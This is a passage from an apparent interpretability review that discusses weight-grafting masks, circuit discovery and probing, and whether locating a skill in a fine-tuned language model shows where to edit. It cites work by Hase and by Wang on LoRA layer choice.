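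Researchers can also limit the search by ranking weights with a formula that needs no labelled examples, which leaves less room for the selection to fit the task. Nief and colleagues avoid this problem almost entirely because they choose tokens and components by hand and optimize nothing. After learning a graft, researchers could run circuit discovery on the grafted and fine-tuned models to check whether both use the same heads.

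Adding a similar completeness term to grafting might improve it. The search would also require that returning the region to its pretrained values removes the skill, which would push the mask to include backup copies. A mask can also meet this requirement if reverting its weights breaks something that every task needs, so a separate check should confirm that the reverted model loses only the new skill.

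### Can scattered weights explain a computation?

A list of 8,500 weights doesn't show what the model calculates. The circuit for the box task is more informative because it describes steps, from finding the right object's position to fetching the object. A mask can still establish how much of the weight update is enough for a skill, even if the steps are unknown.

Masks can also help find the steps in a computation if the search targets a specific intermediate variable. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes circuit probing, which learns a mask over weights to find the smallest subnetwork that computes a proposed variable. For the box task, the variable could be the position of the correct object. A good control would be to repeat the search with a variable that the model has no reason to compute. If that search found an equally small subnetwork,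 the first result would be weak evidence that the model computes the object's position.

Prakash and colleagues used a related method to assign roles to heads. They learned masks over the heads' outputs, using pairs of prompts designed so that copying the object, the box label or the position would each produce a different answer. Running the same test on a grafted model could show whether the graft improves the transfer of positions, the fetching of objects or something else.

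### Does locating a skill show where to edit?

Researchers often support a claim about location by changing the part they identified and showing that the model's behaviour changes. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) points out that such a success does not show whether edits work better where the localization is stronger, whether editing that part is necessary, or whether it is the best place to edit. Nief and colleagues cite this work as evidence that stored knowledge in language models can be changed by edits in many different places.

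The flexibility is similar to that of training subsets, where many different subsets of weights can be trained to do the same task. It is a strong objection to using a mask to guide future edits, but a weaker one to claims about what past fine-tuning did, because a graft tests the effect of an existing weight update, not where another update could have worked.

Chen and colleagues also argue that if training moves the circuit, freezing everything outside the circuit found beforehand may prevent the model from reaching a better solution. In their view, locating components before an update has seemed to work mainly because researchers tried it on knowledge tasks, which depend on the more stable feed-forward layers.

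Knowing where a skill sits can still help with training. Wang and colleagues identified the five layers whose edges had changed most during fine-tuning and gave them larger LoRA matrices in a new run. Averaged over five arithmetic tasks, this scored 92.6%, against 88.6% when they chose five layers at random. The lead shrank from 4 points to 2 when all the matrices were larger, so the choice of layers mattered more when there were fewer weights to train. But the method requires a circuit from a model that has already learned the task, so it doesn't predict the right layers in advance.

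A fair test would compare edits to strongly localized, weakly localized and random parts of the model, all of equal size, with the learning rate tuned separately for each. If edits worked better in more strongly localized parts, the mask would be a useful guide to editing. If they worked equally well in all the parts, the mask could still describe the fine-tuned model correctly, but it wouldn't help in choosing where to edit next.
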